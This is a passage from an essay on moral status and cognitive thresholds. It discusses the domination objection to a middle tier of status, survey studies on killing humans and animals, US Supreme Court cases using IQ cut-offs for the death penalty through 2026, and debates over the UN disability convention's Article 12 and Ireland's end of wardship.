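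Terrill accepts Buchanan's highest level of status but argues that we would lose it if enhanced beings existed. If no status is higher than full status, and "post-persons" have a higher status than ours, then we must have only partial status. This argument assumes what Buchanan denies, because Terrill defines post-persons as radically enhanced persons with a higher status. Buchanan can reply that radically enhanced persons would not be post-persons.

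Terrill also treats our capacities as rudimentary compared with theirs, so ordinary people would lose status without changing at all. By that reasoning, any person would lose status if much cleverer beings came to exist.

Buchanan's view therefore survives these replies fairly well as a defence of ordinary adults. But it protects them because they can demand a justification, which Ada cannot do. If there is no moral status above personhood, superior beings have no higher status that would entitle them to dominate persons, but this leaves open how persons may treat beings below the threshold.

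### Replies to the objection

Terrill suggests that we should strengthen the protection that comes with partial status now, in case we ever have that status ourselves. This gives even selfish people a reason to care about those in the middle. But the protection he describes is weak, because it rests on Mary Anne Warren's principle that nobody should kill or hurt beings that can feel unless there is no other feasible way to further the goals of beings with a stronger status. If the only way to develop a drug for persons were to experiment on those in the middle, the principle could permit the experiments.

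A better middle status would include some rights that no benefit to others could override. For example, nobody would be allowed to kill Ben, experiment on him, sterilise him or make him work for someone else's profit, though he might have a lower status in other ways. These rights would block the second step of the objection where it matters most.

Defenders of this reply still have to explain why someone with less reason should have such strong rights. If the ability to feel is enough, mice have the same rights and most medical research on them must stop. If more is required, defenders have a second threshold to justify. Once Ben has the same protection from use as Cleo, it is also unclear what makes his moral status lower. The only remaining difference may be that he needs help with some decisions, which is a difference in authority.

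Another reply is to make guardians accountable. A court could review each guardianship regularly, refuse to appoint anyone who would profit from it, and give the person under guardianship an independent advocate. Vitoria's case for Spanish rule over the Indians included no such checks. Sarah Chan, a bioethicist whom Terrill quotes, makes a related point: if an employer mistreats new staff, the remedy is to stop the mistreatment, not to make them employers. But new staff can complain or resign, while people with severe cognitive disabilities often depend on others to notice mistreatment.

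Accountability works best against guardians who break the rules, but it does nothing about rules that permit too much. If the law let doctors experiment on people with this intermediate status whenever the benefits were large enough, a careful and honest court would approve some of the experiments. The judges would also be full persons, who might need the resulting treatments themselves. Accountable guardians are therefore valuable only if the people in their care already have rights that the guardians must respect.

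The most direct reply is that an all-or-nothing criterion treats those below the line even worse. Without a middle tier, Ben has no rights at all, so persons could justify using him without a large benefit. Anyone who rejects a middle status because it exposes Ben to domination should reject the all-or-nothing criterion for the same reason.

This is right about Ben, but it may be wrong about Cleo. Once a middle tier exists, lawmakers may find it easier to raise the line for full status, because those who fall below it keep something. If they moved the line from 5 to 7, Cleo, who scores 6, would lose her full status. Goddard's highest grade of "feeble-mindedness" similarly drew in people who would otherwise have passed as ordinary. A middle tier can therefore lower some people's status as well as raise others', so its defenders need to show that the line for full status will stay where it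 is.

### What people accept in experiments

Philosophers often assume that Nozick's formula matches common sense. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption in ten studies with a total of 4,662 participants, most of them Americans recruited online. A survey cannot show whether common sense is right, since a survey of Virginia's legislators in 1924 would presumably have found strong support for sterilisation.

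In the main scenario, a virus will kill 100 individuals unless someone finds a vaccine by infecting 10 healthy ones, who will die. Participants rated infecting the 10 from 1, absolutely wrong, to 7, absolutely right. In the first study, each of 905 people read about a single species. The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.35 for dogs and 4.85 for pigs. About 65 per cent said that killing 10 humans would never be right, however many it saved, and 25 per cent said the same about pigs.

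Neither half of Nozick's formula quite fits these answers. People who were purely utilitarian about animals should have given ratings close to 7. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (2022) notes that many people give up the rule against harming humans if keeping it has bad enough consequences. Caviola and colleagues concluded that people apply the same kind of rule to every species, and that it gets weaker the less they value the victim.

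Another study asked 142 people about killing 10 individuals to save 100, with humans and pigs in each role.

| Killed | Saved | Participants who judged it right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 humans | 100 pigs | 4.2% |
| 10 humans | 100 humans | 51.4% |
| 10 pigs | 100 pigs | 80.3% |
| 10 pigs | 100 humans | 85.9% |

The permission is almost entirely one-way, as the domination objection predicts. However, the question was very short and may not have made clear that the ten would otherwise have lived, which might help explain why about half the participants accepted killing humans to save humans.

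The study closest to the dispute about cognitive disability had 233 participants. Some read about chimpanzees that could communicate, plan to a limited extent and make some decisions. Others read about human patients with severe cognitive impairments who were less intelligent than the chimpanzees. Both descriptions said the individuals could feel physical and emotional pain. Participants rated killing 10 to save 100 as more acceptable for the chimpanzees (4.43) than for the patients (3.47), even though they believed the chimpanzees were more capable. Most of them therefore do not seem to rank beings by reason alone.

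The study did not include humans without an impairment, so it cannot show whether participants thought the patients had less protection than other people. In the three other studies that put ordinary humans in a version of the vaccine scenario, average ratings ranged from 2.85 to 3.32. The patients' 3.47 is slightly higher, which would mean slightly less protection, but the samples and some details of the scenario differed.

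Reason did make some difference when species stayed the same. The researchers invented extraterrestrials called Atlans and described them to some participants as having language, culture and long-term plans, and to others as acting purely on instinct. Participants rated killing ten Atlans to save a hundred about half a point more acceptable if the Atlans acted on instinct. Whether the Atlans could feel pleasure and pain made no significant difference. The result is less secure than the others because the researchers excluded 187 of the 812 people they recruited for failing a check on their attention or their memory of the description.

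In the last study, 201 people read about either very sensitive puppies or patients in a permanent vegetative state who could feel nothing. Participants were more averse to harming the puppies, but they judged it more acceptable to kill ten puppies to save a hundred (3.80) than to do the same with the patients (3.10). People seem to give human life a protection that doesn't depend on the ability to reason or feel.

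They may protect animals more strongly from suffering than from death. In three studies with 472 participants, reported in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025), people judged torturing an animal to be worse than killing it. For human victims, this difference was much smaller or went the other way. Once the researchers controlled for how much of a mind participants thought the victim had, species also affected judgements about suffering less than it affected judgements about killing. These answers fit a middle status with a strong right not to be made to suffer and a weaker right to life, or none. That status would protect Ada from cruelty, but not from a painless death that benefited someone else.

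## An IQ score as the line: the death penalty in the United States since 2002

In the United States, a score on an intelligence test can determine whether a state may execute someone. Most cognitive thresholds take a right away from people who fall below them, but falling below this one protects a person from execution.

The reversal also changes what each side wants to prove. In the 1920s, Virginia's officials argued that Carrie Buck was less able than she was, so that they could sterilise her. In the 1990s, Virginia's prosecutors argued that a murderer named Daryl Atkins was more able than his test score suggested, so that the state could execute him. A low score now helps the defendant, so examiners have to consider whether he is trying to get one. Their worst mistake would be to overestimate his ability, because the state could then execute someone it should have spared.

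### Atkins v. Virginia

In August 1996, Atkins and another man abducted Eric Nesbitt, robbed him and drove him to an isolated place, where one of them shot him eight times. Each blamed the other, and the jury believed the accomplice. A defence psychologist measured Atkins's IQ at 59, but the jury sentenced him to death. At a second sentencing hearing, a psychologist for the state, who had not given Atkins an intelligence test, testified that he was of "average intelligence, at least", and the jury again sentenced him to death.

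In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that executing people with intellectual disability is "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the Eighth Amendment to the Constitution forbids. In 1989 the Court had allowed such executions as long as the jury could treat the disability as a reason for mercy. By 2002, eighteen states with the death penalty had banned them.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, also gave reasons of his own. He argued that the death penalty is reserved for the most blameworthy murderers. The average murderer does not qualify, and people who reason poorly and struggle to control their impulses are even less blameworthy. They are also less likely to be deterred, because they are less able to consider the possibility of execution and change their behaviour. And they face a special risk of wrongful execution, because they may confess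 falsely, give their lawyers less help, and seem to feel no remorse. Jurors may also treat the disability as a sign that the defendant will be dangerous in future.

None of these reasons implies that people with intellectual disability have a lower moral status. Stevens wrote that they often know right from wrong, can stand trial and should face punishment for their crimes. The Court used their limited reasoning only to decide how much blame they deserve, which is easier to defend than using it to decide whether they have moral status.

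### From "approximately 70" to exactly 70

Stevens quoted the three-part clinical definition of intellectual disability, which requires intellectual functioning significantly below average, limited everyday skills and onset before age 18. He did not set a maximum IQ score. One footnote gave the upper limit of mild disability as "approximately 70", and another put the usual cut-off between 70 and 75. He left the states to decide how to apply the ban.

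Some states then set an exact IQ limit. Alabama's highest court required an IQ of 70 or below. Florida's statute required a score at least two standard deviations below average, which is 70 or below on a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Florida's courts refused to hear any other evidence of disability from a prisoner who scored 71.

Freddie Lee Hall was on Florida's death row for the 1978 murder of Karol Hurst. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as having an intellectual disability. Before *Atkins*, a judge had accepted that he had been disabled all his life but sentenced him to death anyway. Over 40 years, Hall took nine IQ tests, with scores from 60 to 80. The court excluded the two scores below 70 on evidentiary grounds. At the hearing on his *Atkins* claim, his experts presented scores of 73, 80 and 71, according to *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement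 Error, and the Death Penalty*. All three were too high to meet Florida's cutoff.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down Florida's strict IQ cut-off at 70 by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that clinicians read an IQ score as a range and also consider other evidence. If a prisoner's score is within the test's margin of error, a court must let him present evidence about his everyday skills. Kennedy found that at most nine states had a strict cut-off like Florida's.

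The ruling moved the cut-off but did not entirely remove it. With a five-point margin, a prisoner who scores 75 can present other evidence, but one who scores 76 may not be able to. Hall's side conceded that a fixed cut-off at 75 would be acceptable. The new cut-off matters less than the old one, though, because a prisoner who scores 75 must still prove his disability.

Bobby Moore killed someone during an attempted robbery in 1980. One of his IQ scores was 74, with a range of 69 to 79. Texas's highest criminal court reasoned that depression and the wish to avoid execution had probably lowered the score, so his real ability was in the upper part of the range. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that such facts about a prisoner cannot narrow the test's range, and that the Texas court had relied too much on Moore's strengths and his good behaviour in prison. The Congressional Research Service's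 *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Texas court ruled against Moore again, and that in 2019 the Supreme Court reversed it again and concluded that he had an intellectual disability.

Moore's result also depended on which tests counted. Six of his scores averaged 70.66, but the Texas court accepted only two, 74 and 78, which average 76.

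### What a score of 72 means

Someone who takes several IQ tests will usually get different scores. He may be tired, anxious, depressed or uncooperative one day, and an examiner may give a test badly. Psychologists define a person's "true" IQ as the average score he would get over a great many independent attempts at the test.

The standard error of measurement estimates how far a single score is likely to be from that average. Suppose a man scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 3. One standard error either side gives a range of 69 to 75, which psychologists call a 68 per cent confidence interval. Two standard errors give a 95 per cent interval of 66 to 78.

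Both ranges include 70, but values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends. If errors follow a bell curve and we know nothing else about the man, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or lower is about one in four. Allowing for how common different IQs are lowers it to about one in seven. Nearly twice as many people have an IQ between 70 and 75 as between 65 and 70, so someone who scores 72 is more likely to have a true IQ a little above 72 than a little below.

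A single score of 72 is therefore too uncertain for a court to end the inquiry, but it does not show that the man probably has an IQ of 70 or less. *Hall* requires only that the court hear more evidence.

Further tests can reduce the doubt. If five tests each have a standard error of 3 and their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 3 ÷ √5, or about 1.3. But the errors may not be independent. Kennedy warned that a flawed test, or one given in the same flawed way each time, can repeatedly produce the same wrong score.

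### Joseph Smith's five scores

In 1997 Joseph Smith and a friend lured Durk Van Dam to an isolated place in Alabama, robbed him and beat him to death. Smith had scored 75 and 74 on two IQ tests at school, and his school had classified him as having a mild intellectual disability. He scored 72 before his sentencing in 1998. After *Atkins*, Alabama's courts rejected his claim to have an intellectual disability, but a federal appeals court ordered a new hearing. His own expert then measured his IQ at 78, while the state's expert measured it at 74.

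These scores can support opposite verdicts, depending on how a court reads them.

| Way of reading the scores | Result | 70 or below? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 74.6 | No |
| Median, the middle score | 74 | No |
| Highest score | 78 | No |
| Overlap of the 95 per cent ranges for the three most recent tests | 72 to 78 | No |
| Bottom of the range for the lowest score, one standard error below 72 | 69 | Yes |
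| All the scores together with other evidence | A judgement, not a number | The trial judge found that Smith had an intellectual disability |

A composite score is another option. It is further from 100 than the average is, because scoring low on five different tests is rarer than scoring equally low on one. If every pair of Smith's tests had a correlation of 0.9, for example, his composite would be about 73.5.

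If the five tests have independent errors of the size just described, Smith's average is more than three standard errors above 70, and the chance that his true IQ is 70 or less is well under one in a thousand.

The federal trial judge had to decide whether Smith's intellectual functioning was significantly below average, not just estimate his IQ, and called this a "close case". Smith had done poorly at school, found it hard to live on his own, and had trouble buying groceries and keeping a bank account. But he could read at the level of a sixteen- or seventeen-year-old, which the state's expert thought was inconsistent with intellectual disability. The expert also thought the uneven results within Smith's test suggested a learning disability. The judge doubted some of the expert's testimony because it contradicted what he had said in earlier cases. In 2021 the judge found that Smith had an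 intellectual disability and set aside his death sentence.

The appeal court agreed in 2023, partly because the range for Smith's lowest score went down to 69. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 and asked whether the appeal court had relied on that fact alone. The appeal court replied that it had considered all the evidence together.

### The dismissal of Hamm v. Smith

Alabama appealed again, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should consider several IQ scores. Alabama's lawyers argued that a court must combine them and that the combined result must be 70 or below. They suggested using the median, the average, a composite, the overlap of the ranges, or the highest score, all of which put Smith above 70.

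On 21 May 2026, the Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* without answering the question, which left in place the ruling that Alabama cannot execute Smith. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal. Sotomayor pointed out that Alabama had not asked the trial judge to combine the scores, and that none of the experts, including Alabama's own, had done so. No legislature or appeal court seemed to have adopted Alabama's proposed rule either.

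Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined most of it, but only Justice Clarence Thomas joined the part that examined the lower courts' reasoning. To argue against using the bottom of the lowest range, Alito described a pupil who takes a test every year and scores 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. He argued that nobody would think this pupil's IQ was 70, but a court using that method would have to go on to consider everyday skills.

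This is a decisive objection to using one low score as proof. Alito was less convincing when he argued that higher scores are more reliable because tiredness, anxiety and faking can lower a score, while there is "no reason why" a test would overestimate someone. He also wrote that a person's scores form a bell curve around the true IQ, which would make about half of them overestimates. A professional association for intellectual disability made the opposite argument, that when several scores are just above the boundary, the true IQ may be lower than those scores. It attributed this to regression to the mean, but that effect usually suggests a true score closer to 100. Composite scores would have given the association a better argument.

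The more important disagreement was over what Smith had to prove. Alito thought Smith had to show an IQ of 70 or less, and that evidence about groceries and bank accounts could not lower an estimate based on tests. He reasoned that if Texas could not use Moore's depression to raise Moore's score, the judge could not use Smith's daily life to lower Smith's. Sotomayor answered that the judge had not changed any score. The judge had accepted the whole range for each test and used the other evidence to decide whether Smith's functioning was significantly below average.

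Sotomayor had the better reading of the earlier cases, since in 2019 the Court concluded that Moore had an intellectual disability even though both scores Texas accepted were above 70. But Alito was right that this approach makes outcomes less predictable. The trial judge admitted that Smith's case depended largely on which expert to believe. A fixed method for combining scores would make the arithmetic more consistent, but Alito also allowed experts to judge where a person's scores cluster, which would bring back much of the same dispute.

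### Victor Saldaño

A month later, the Court turned away a prisoner with scores close to Smith's. Victor Saldaño and an accomplice kidnapped Paul King in Plano, Texas, robbed him and shot him dead, as Runnels (2026) reported in *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate*. Saldaño scored 73 on an IQ test given by a defence expert and 74 on one given by the state's expert. Two defence experts and the state's expert concluded that he had an intellectual disability.

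Sotomayor (2026), in *Saldaño v. Texas*, described some of the evidence about Saldaño. He had to repeat sixth grade and had difficulty washing, dressing and feeding himself. Cars hit him twice because he could not understand his family's explanations of how to avoid them. He once waited outside his uncle's house for two days without food, although other relatives lived nearby.

Texas restricts late claims, and Saldaño had not raised this one in his earlier appeals. He argued that Texas would have rejected it then, under the standards it used before *Moore*. Prosecutors supported his request for a hearing, but the state's highest criminal court refused it in a single paragraph on the strength of his evidence. On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Sotomayor dissented, joined by Jackson and Justice Elena Kagan. She warned that Texas might execute Saldaño without any court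 having decided whether he had an intellectual disability. His lawyers said they would keep trying to prevent the execution, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case in capital case* (2026).

Smith's median score was 74, and the scores Sotomayor cited for Saldaño were 73 and 74, so their IQs probably don't explain why their cases ended differently. Smith got a hearing although his experts disagreed with the state's, while Saldaño did not get one even though his experts and the state's agreed. For people near a threshold, procedure can matter more than the capacity the threshold is meant to measure.

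Texas has heeded *Moore* to some extent. Runnels reports that 20 men who claimed to have an intellectual disability have come off the state's death row since 2017. But in May 2026 Texas executed Edward Busby, who made the same claim, after the Supreme Court lifted a stay of his execution.

### Whether the line belongs at 70

An IQ limit of 70 is a statistical convention, so even a perfect test could not show that it is the right one. The official American definition of intellectual disability used a higher limit until 1973. On a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of people have an IQ below 70 and 4.8 per cent have one below 75. Raising the limit from 70 to 75 would therefore roughly double the number of people below it, without changing how well anyone reasons or how much blame they deserve.

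The abilities that Stevens thought relevant to blame, such as controlling impulses and learning from mistakes, come in degrees. A man with an IQ of 76 who follows a friend into a robbery on impulse may be less blameworthy than a man with an IQ of 68 who plans one for weeks. Alito was right to object that evidence about cooking or earnings does little to show whether someone deserves to die, but an IQ score, which measures puzzle-solving, doesn't measure blame either.

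Thomas would overrule *Atkins*. He noted that the English common law excused people only if their disability was so severe that they could not tell good from evil, a level the Court has associated with an IQ of around 25. He also argued that *Atkins* degrades people with mild disability by treating them as if they could not have known better. But *Atkins* allows states to convict them and impose any other lawful punishment, so it treats them as responsible, only less so than the worst offenders.

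Another alternative is to let juries weigh each defendant's disability, as they did before 2002. Chief Justice William Rehnquist defended this approach in his dissent in *Atkins*. Juries could then consider blame directly, but the record is not reassuring. Atkins's jury sentenced him to death knowing that he had scored 59. The judge who sentenced Hall to death accepted that his disability was lifelong. In 1986 Georgia executed Jerome Bowden, who had an IQ of 65, because the parole board concluded that he understood his crime and his punishment.

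A line at 65 would have been high enough to protect Atkins and Bowden, and one at 75 would have covered Smith's median score and the scores that Sotomayor cited for Saldaño. So the case for having some fixed line is much stronger than the case for putting it at 70. Neither the clinicians nor the judges have offered a reason based on blame for choosing that number.

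## Legal capacity without a mental test: the UN disability convention since 2006

Since 2014, a United Nations committee has argued that people should not have to meet any mental threshold to have the legal authority to make their own decisions. Raising the IQ limit for executions from 70 to 75, by contrast, would change who falls below the limit but still keep one.

### Article 12 and the General Comment

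The UN General Assembly adopted the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* in December 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people enjoy legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must give them access to any support they need to exercise this capacity, and must have safeguards against abuse.

Article 12 mentions neither guardians nor tests of competence. The National Disability Authority's *Realising Article 12 UNCRPD in Ireland* quotes two legal scholars who call this ambiguity "the price of agreement". *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (Craigie, Bach and colleagues, 2019) reports a panel debate in which the barrister Oliver Lewis recalled that a footnote suddenly appeared during the tense negotiations of August 2006. It would have let the term "legal capacity" in Arabic, Chinese and Russian mean only the capacity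 to hold rights. Disability organisations lobbied successfully to have it deleted.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014), the expert body that monitors the treaty, then adopted the strictest reading of it in *General comment No. 1*. The comment distinguishes mental capacity, which is skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, which it says every human being has. A lack of skill "must not be used as justification for denying legal capacity". The comment concludes that states must abolish guardianship, and that they can't keep it for people who fail a test, even if they also offer support. General comments carry weight as interpretations of a treaty, but they do not bind national courts.

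The Committee also rejected "best interests" as a standard for adults. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Suppose a man smoked a pipe in his garden every evening for forty years and can no longer communicate. A carer who follows his best interests might take the pipe away, while one who follows the best interpretation of his will would probably light it for him.

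### The charge of discrimination

The Committee rejected functional tests of competence for two reasons. It said that states apply them in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that assessors presume to know the inner workings of someone's mind and then deny that person a basic right.

Sándor Gurbai, a legal scholar on the same panel, explained the discrimination argument in more detail. States may limit legal capacity for reasons unrelated to disability, such as bankruptcy. A rule that removes authority from anyone who cannot weigh information also does not mention disability, so it would be at most indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral rule that mainly disadvantages one group. A state can defend such a rule by showing that it is necessary and proportionate. But the Committee treated poor decision-making skill as itself a forbidden ground, which makes the rule direct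 discrimination. Gurbai thinks this is harder to justify.

Gurbai admitted that the Convention does not list this ground. He defended adding it because states do not test everyone. He argued that if restricting people who fail a test were an accepted way to protect adults, it would apply to adults without disabilities too.

This is a good objection to the English test, which requires an impairment, but a weaker one to a test that covers everybody. In 2006 the legal scholar John Dawson and the psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed a single law under which doctors could treat people without consent only if those people lacked capacity, whatever the cause. The Committee also accepts maturity as a reason to give children less authority, provided that disabled children are treated the same as other children, so it does not think skill is always irrelevant to authority.

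### Signing a lease with support

Ben, who scores 4 on the ten-point scale, wants to rent a flat. He knows that he wants to live near his brother and keep a cat, but he cannot work out what he can afford or what a break clause is. Under the Committee's rules, he might sign a lease in this way:

1. The letting agency gives him the terms in plain language or pictures.
2. Ben chooses his sister Ruth as his supporter. Her role has legal recognition, so the landlord can check who she is.
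3. Ruth visits flats with him, does the sums and shows him how much money each flat would leave for food.
4. Ben decides and signs. The lease is his, and Ruth has no veto.
5. If Ruth ignores his wishes, Ben can dismiss her, and other people can challenge what she has done.

The support must be free or nearly free, and Ben does not have to fail a capacity assessment to get it.

Michael Bach, a Canadian researcher on disability, has tried to explain why the decision is still Ben's. In his account, a person exercises legal capacity if three conditions hold: the person has shown a genuine intention or others can reasonably interpret one, supporters can turn it into a workable plan, and the person has the adjustments needed to carry it out. Somebody must understand the consequences, but that can be the supporter. Ben wants to live with a cat near his brother, and Ruth understands the break clause.

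A functional test would often lead to the same result, since good practice requires assessors to offer help before they find anyone incompetent. But suppose Ben wants a flat that would cost nine tenths of his income, and no explanation helps him understand this. A court applying a functional test could stop him, while the Committee would let him sign because he has "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

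Ben would then owe the rent. A finding of incapacity takes away a person's authority to decide, but it can also release him from a contract that the landlord knew he did not understand. Without that protection, Ben needs laws that protect every tenant from exploitative contracts. Such laws would also help careless tenants who have no disability, which is a reason in favour of the Committee's position, but a country should have them in place before it abolishes the old protection.

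### When the will is missing, divided or borrowed

Some people never express a will about the decision at hand. Bach supports the Convention, but he thinks the claim that enough time and help will always reveal a decision "fails on a reality test" for people with profound intellectual disabilities. Arlene Kanter, a law professor who defends the Committee's position, accepts that someone else may then have to decide, guided by what the person would want.

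Ada, who has a radical cognitive disability, relaxes in quiet rooms and cries in noisy ones. Her behaviour is evidence of where she would prefer to live, but nothing in it shows whether she would want chemotherapy. A supporter interpreting her will can only assume that she wants what most people want, or what would be good for her, and the second assumption amounts to the best-interests standard. *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* points out that the Committee wrote too generally to develop all its claims fully. The psychiatrist Scott Kim argued on the panel that another person chooses and applies whatever rule we use for someone who cannot decide. He is right about Ada's chemotherapy, but for her choice of home, the Committee's rule requires a supporter to look for evidence about her that a busy guardian might ignore.

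A person's will can also be divided. Graham Morgan, another member of the panel, has a diagnosis of schizophrenia and believes he is a devil bringing about the end of the world. He had been under compulsory treatment in the community for nine years, during which he bought a house, got divorced and signed a book contract. He once ran from a hospital intending to set himself alight on a beach, and nurses brought him back. He thinks he would otherwise have died and that the state was right to override him.

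The Committee says states must respect a person's decisions even in a crisis. It encourages people to write down their wishes in advance, but this does not help those who never did so. Kanter suggests emergency laws that apply to everyone, disabled or not. Such a law would let a police officer stop anyone from setting themselves on fire, but it would not obviously justify nine years of medication.

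Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, meaning their settled values, from their preferences, meaning what they want now. If the two conflict, he proposes that the will should usually prevail. This fits the day Morgan ran to the beach, since he otherwise loves his life and his partner. It is harder to apply to his medication, because he says that even now he would stop taking it if given the choice, so the wish to refuse it may be one of his settled attitudes. Someone has to judge which of his wishes expresses his will, and that judgement resembles a capacity assessment.

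Other patients disagree with Morgan about compulsion, and many have described serious harm from it, but his view is not unusual. In a 2015 report by HUG, an advocacy group for users of mental health services in the Scottish Highlands, 87 per cent of the members consulted thought that compulsory treatment was sometimes necessary.

Finally, what appears to be a person's will may be the supporter's. The Committee requires protection against undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. Ruth might influence Ben without any of these signs. If she wants him nearby to babysit, she could show him three flats, all in her street, and let him choose freely. She would have told no lies, Ben might be delighted with his flat, and a landlord who checked her registration would see nothing wrong.

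### The case for keeping a test

Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mental capacity* that the Committee attacked an idea that is not part of modern law, namely that capacity can be measured like blood pressure. Judges ask an assessor for reasons that other people can examine and challenge. Officials do something similar when they decide whether a young asylum seeker without documents is under eighteen.

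They also accept that capacity is partly a social judgement. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court heard the case of JB, a disabled man who wanted sexual relationships but could not understand, or take into account, that a partner must consent. Psychologists could describe what he failed to grasp, but only the court could decide whether that information was relevant, and it held that it was. The court also rejected the argument that this set a special standard for disabled people, reasoning that everyone needs a partner's consent.

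The court's answer is not quite complete. Everyone must have a partner's consent, but a man without an impairment who fails to grasp this keeps his legal capacity unless he commits a crime, while JB could lose his before committing one. The danger to other people may well justify the restriction, but then the restriction should be based on that danger and apply to anyone who poses it.

Abolishing tests of mental capacity would also affect other areas of law. If courts could never find a defendant unable to follow a trial, they might convict people who could not defend themselves. Gerald Neuman, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee quoted by Ruck Keene and colleagues, thinks the disability committee's "absolutism" endangers many people with moderate or severe dementia. Lewis criticizes the disability committee for putting a narrow kind of autonomy above health, happiness and a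 life free of pain. According to *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, Dawson finds ambiguities and inconsistencies between different rights in the Convention.

Kanter replies that guardianship has not provided the protection its defenders promised, and that people without disabilities are allowed to endanger themselves as long as they break no law. This is a strong argument against the way many countries use guardianship, but it does not show that a person with delirium who believes her doctors are impostors has made a decision about surgery. Kim, who uses that example, also denies that respect for people depends on their mental abilities. But he distinguishes protection from authority, and thinks that full respect does not require giving everyone the final word.

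Defenders of the Committee who accept that Ada cannot decide about chemotherapy have conceded the critics' main factual claim. The two sides still disagree about how often such cases arise and what people who decide on someone else's behalf should aim to do. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* draws on the Committee's approach but notes that the Committee never explained precisely what "best interests" or "will and preferences" means.

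The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities may have softened its position. It recommended that Australia adopt a national framework for supported decision-making from a 2014 law reform report, which assumed that a functional test need not discriminate. Ruck Keene and colleagues take this as a sign that the Committee's original position was untenable. But the Committee could recommend the framework without accepting every assumption behind it, and it has not withdrawn the General Comment. In 2025 it told the European Union that a draft regulation on protecting adults across borders did not conform with the Convention.

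### Four national reforms

Peru, Colombia, Spain and Ireland have all rewritten their laws with Article 12 in mind. Each still lets someone else decide in some cases.

| Country | What the reform abolished | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Peru (2018) | Guardianship on the ground of disability | Judges may appoint supporters for people who cannot express a will. Guardianship remains for some others, such as spendthrifts and habitual drunkards |
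| Colombia (2019) | Court orders declaring disabled adults incapable | Judges may assign support at someone else's request if a person cannot express a will by any means |
| Spain (2021) | Declarations of incapacity and full guardianship for adults | In exceptional cases, a court-appointed "curator" may act as the person's representative |
| Ireland (in force 2023) | Wardship, under which the High Court controlled a person's affairs | A functional test, and representatives who decide for those who fail it |

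Peru and Colombia came closest to what the Committee wanted, because neither kept a general test of decision-making skill. But both still check whether a person can express a will, a much lower threshold that Ben would easily pass.

In September 2021, within a week of Spain's new law taking effect, the Supreme Court imposed support on a man with a hoarding disorder who had filled his home with rubbish and refused all help. The court reasoned that his disorder prevented him from seeing that he needed support. It may have been right to intervene, since the rubbish also affected his neighbours, but the Committee does not count help as support if the person has refused it and cannot end it.

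Some of the evidence about results in South America comes from small projects. *Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021) examined three projects in Peru, Colombia and Argentina that disability organisations, families and other civil society groups had set up. Such projects can show how to organise support, but not how people fare across a whole country once its courts stop appointing guardians, because most of those people have no such project to join.

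### What happened in Ireland

Irish wardship rested on a lunacy statute of 1871. A ward counted as being of "unsound mind" and lost authority over all their decisions. The law that replaced it allows three levels of help. An assistant gathers and explains information, a co-decision-maker decides jointly with the person, and a representative decides for the person, following their will and preferences as far as practicable. Unlike the English test of capacity, the Irish test does not require that an impairment cause the person's difficulty in making a decision.

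The law gave the courts three years, until April 2026, to release every adult ward. The National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026) reports that there were officially 2,173 adult wards at the start, although 277 of them had already died. Another 166 people entered wardship under old applications. By the end of November 2025, 250 people had left wardship, 210 had died before they could leave, and 1,602 were still wards.

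Of the 250 people who left, 195 received a representative and 22 a co-decision-maker. The other 33 needed no formal support, so the state had been controlling the affairs of people who could manage them. Some of those who left spoke of freedom and of anxiety about making decisions after years without practice.

Nearly four fifths of those released therefore still have someone who can decide for them. This figure alone does not show that the courts chose representatives too readily, because wards may need more help than most people. A more worrying finding is that in five of the 66 hearings the researchers observed, the person could have made decisions jointly with a co-decision-maker, but the court appointed a representative because nobody suitable was willing to take the role. The state keeps a panel of professional representatives but has no panel of co-decision-makers.

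Figures for the whole population follow the same pattern. The Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report* lists more than 2,000 representation orders since 2023 and over 5,000 powers of attorney, by which people choose in advance who will act for them. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* lists only 202 agreements with assistants and 185 with co-decision-makers. Informal help is not registered, so these figures probably understate how much people use lighter support.

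About 1,500 adults were still wards at the end of January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026). The government proposed letting judges extend the deadline by up to 18 months. In August, Ireland told the UN committee that it would keep its formal reservation to the Convention, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026).

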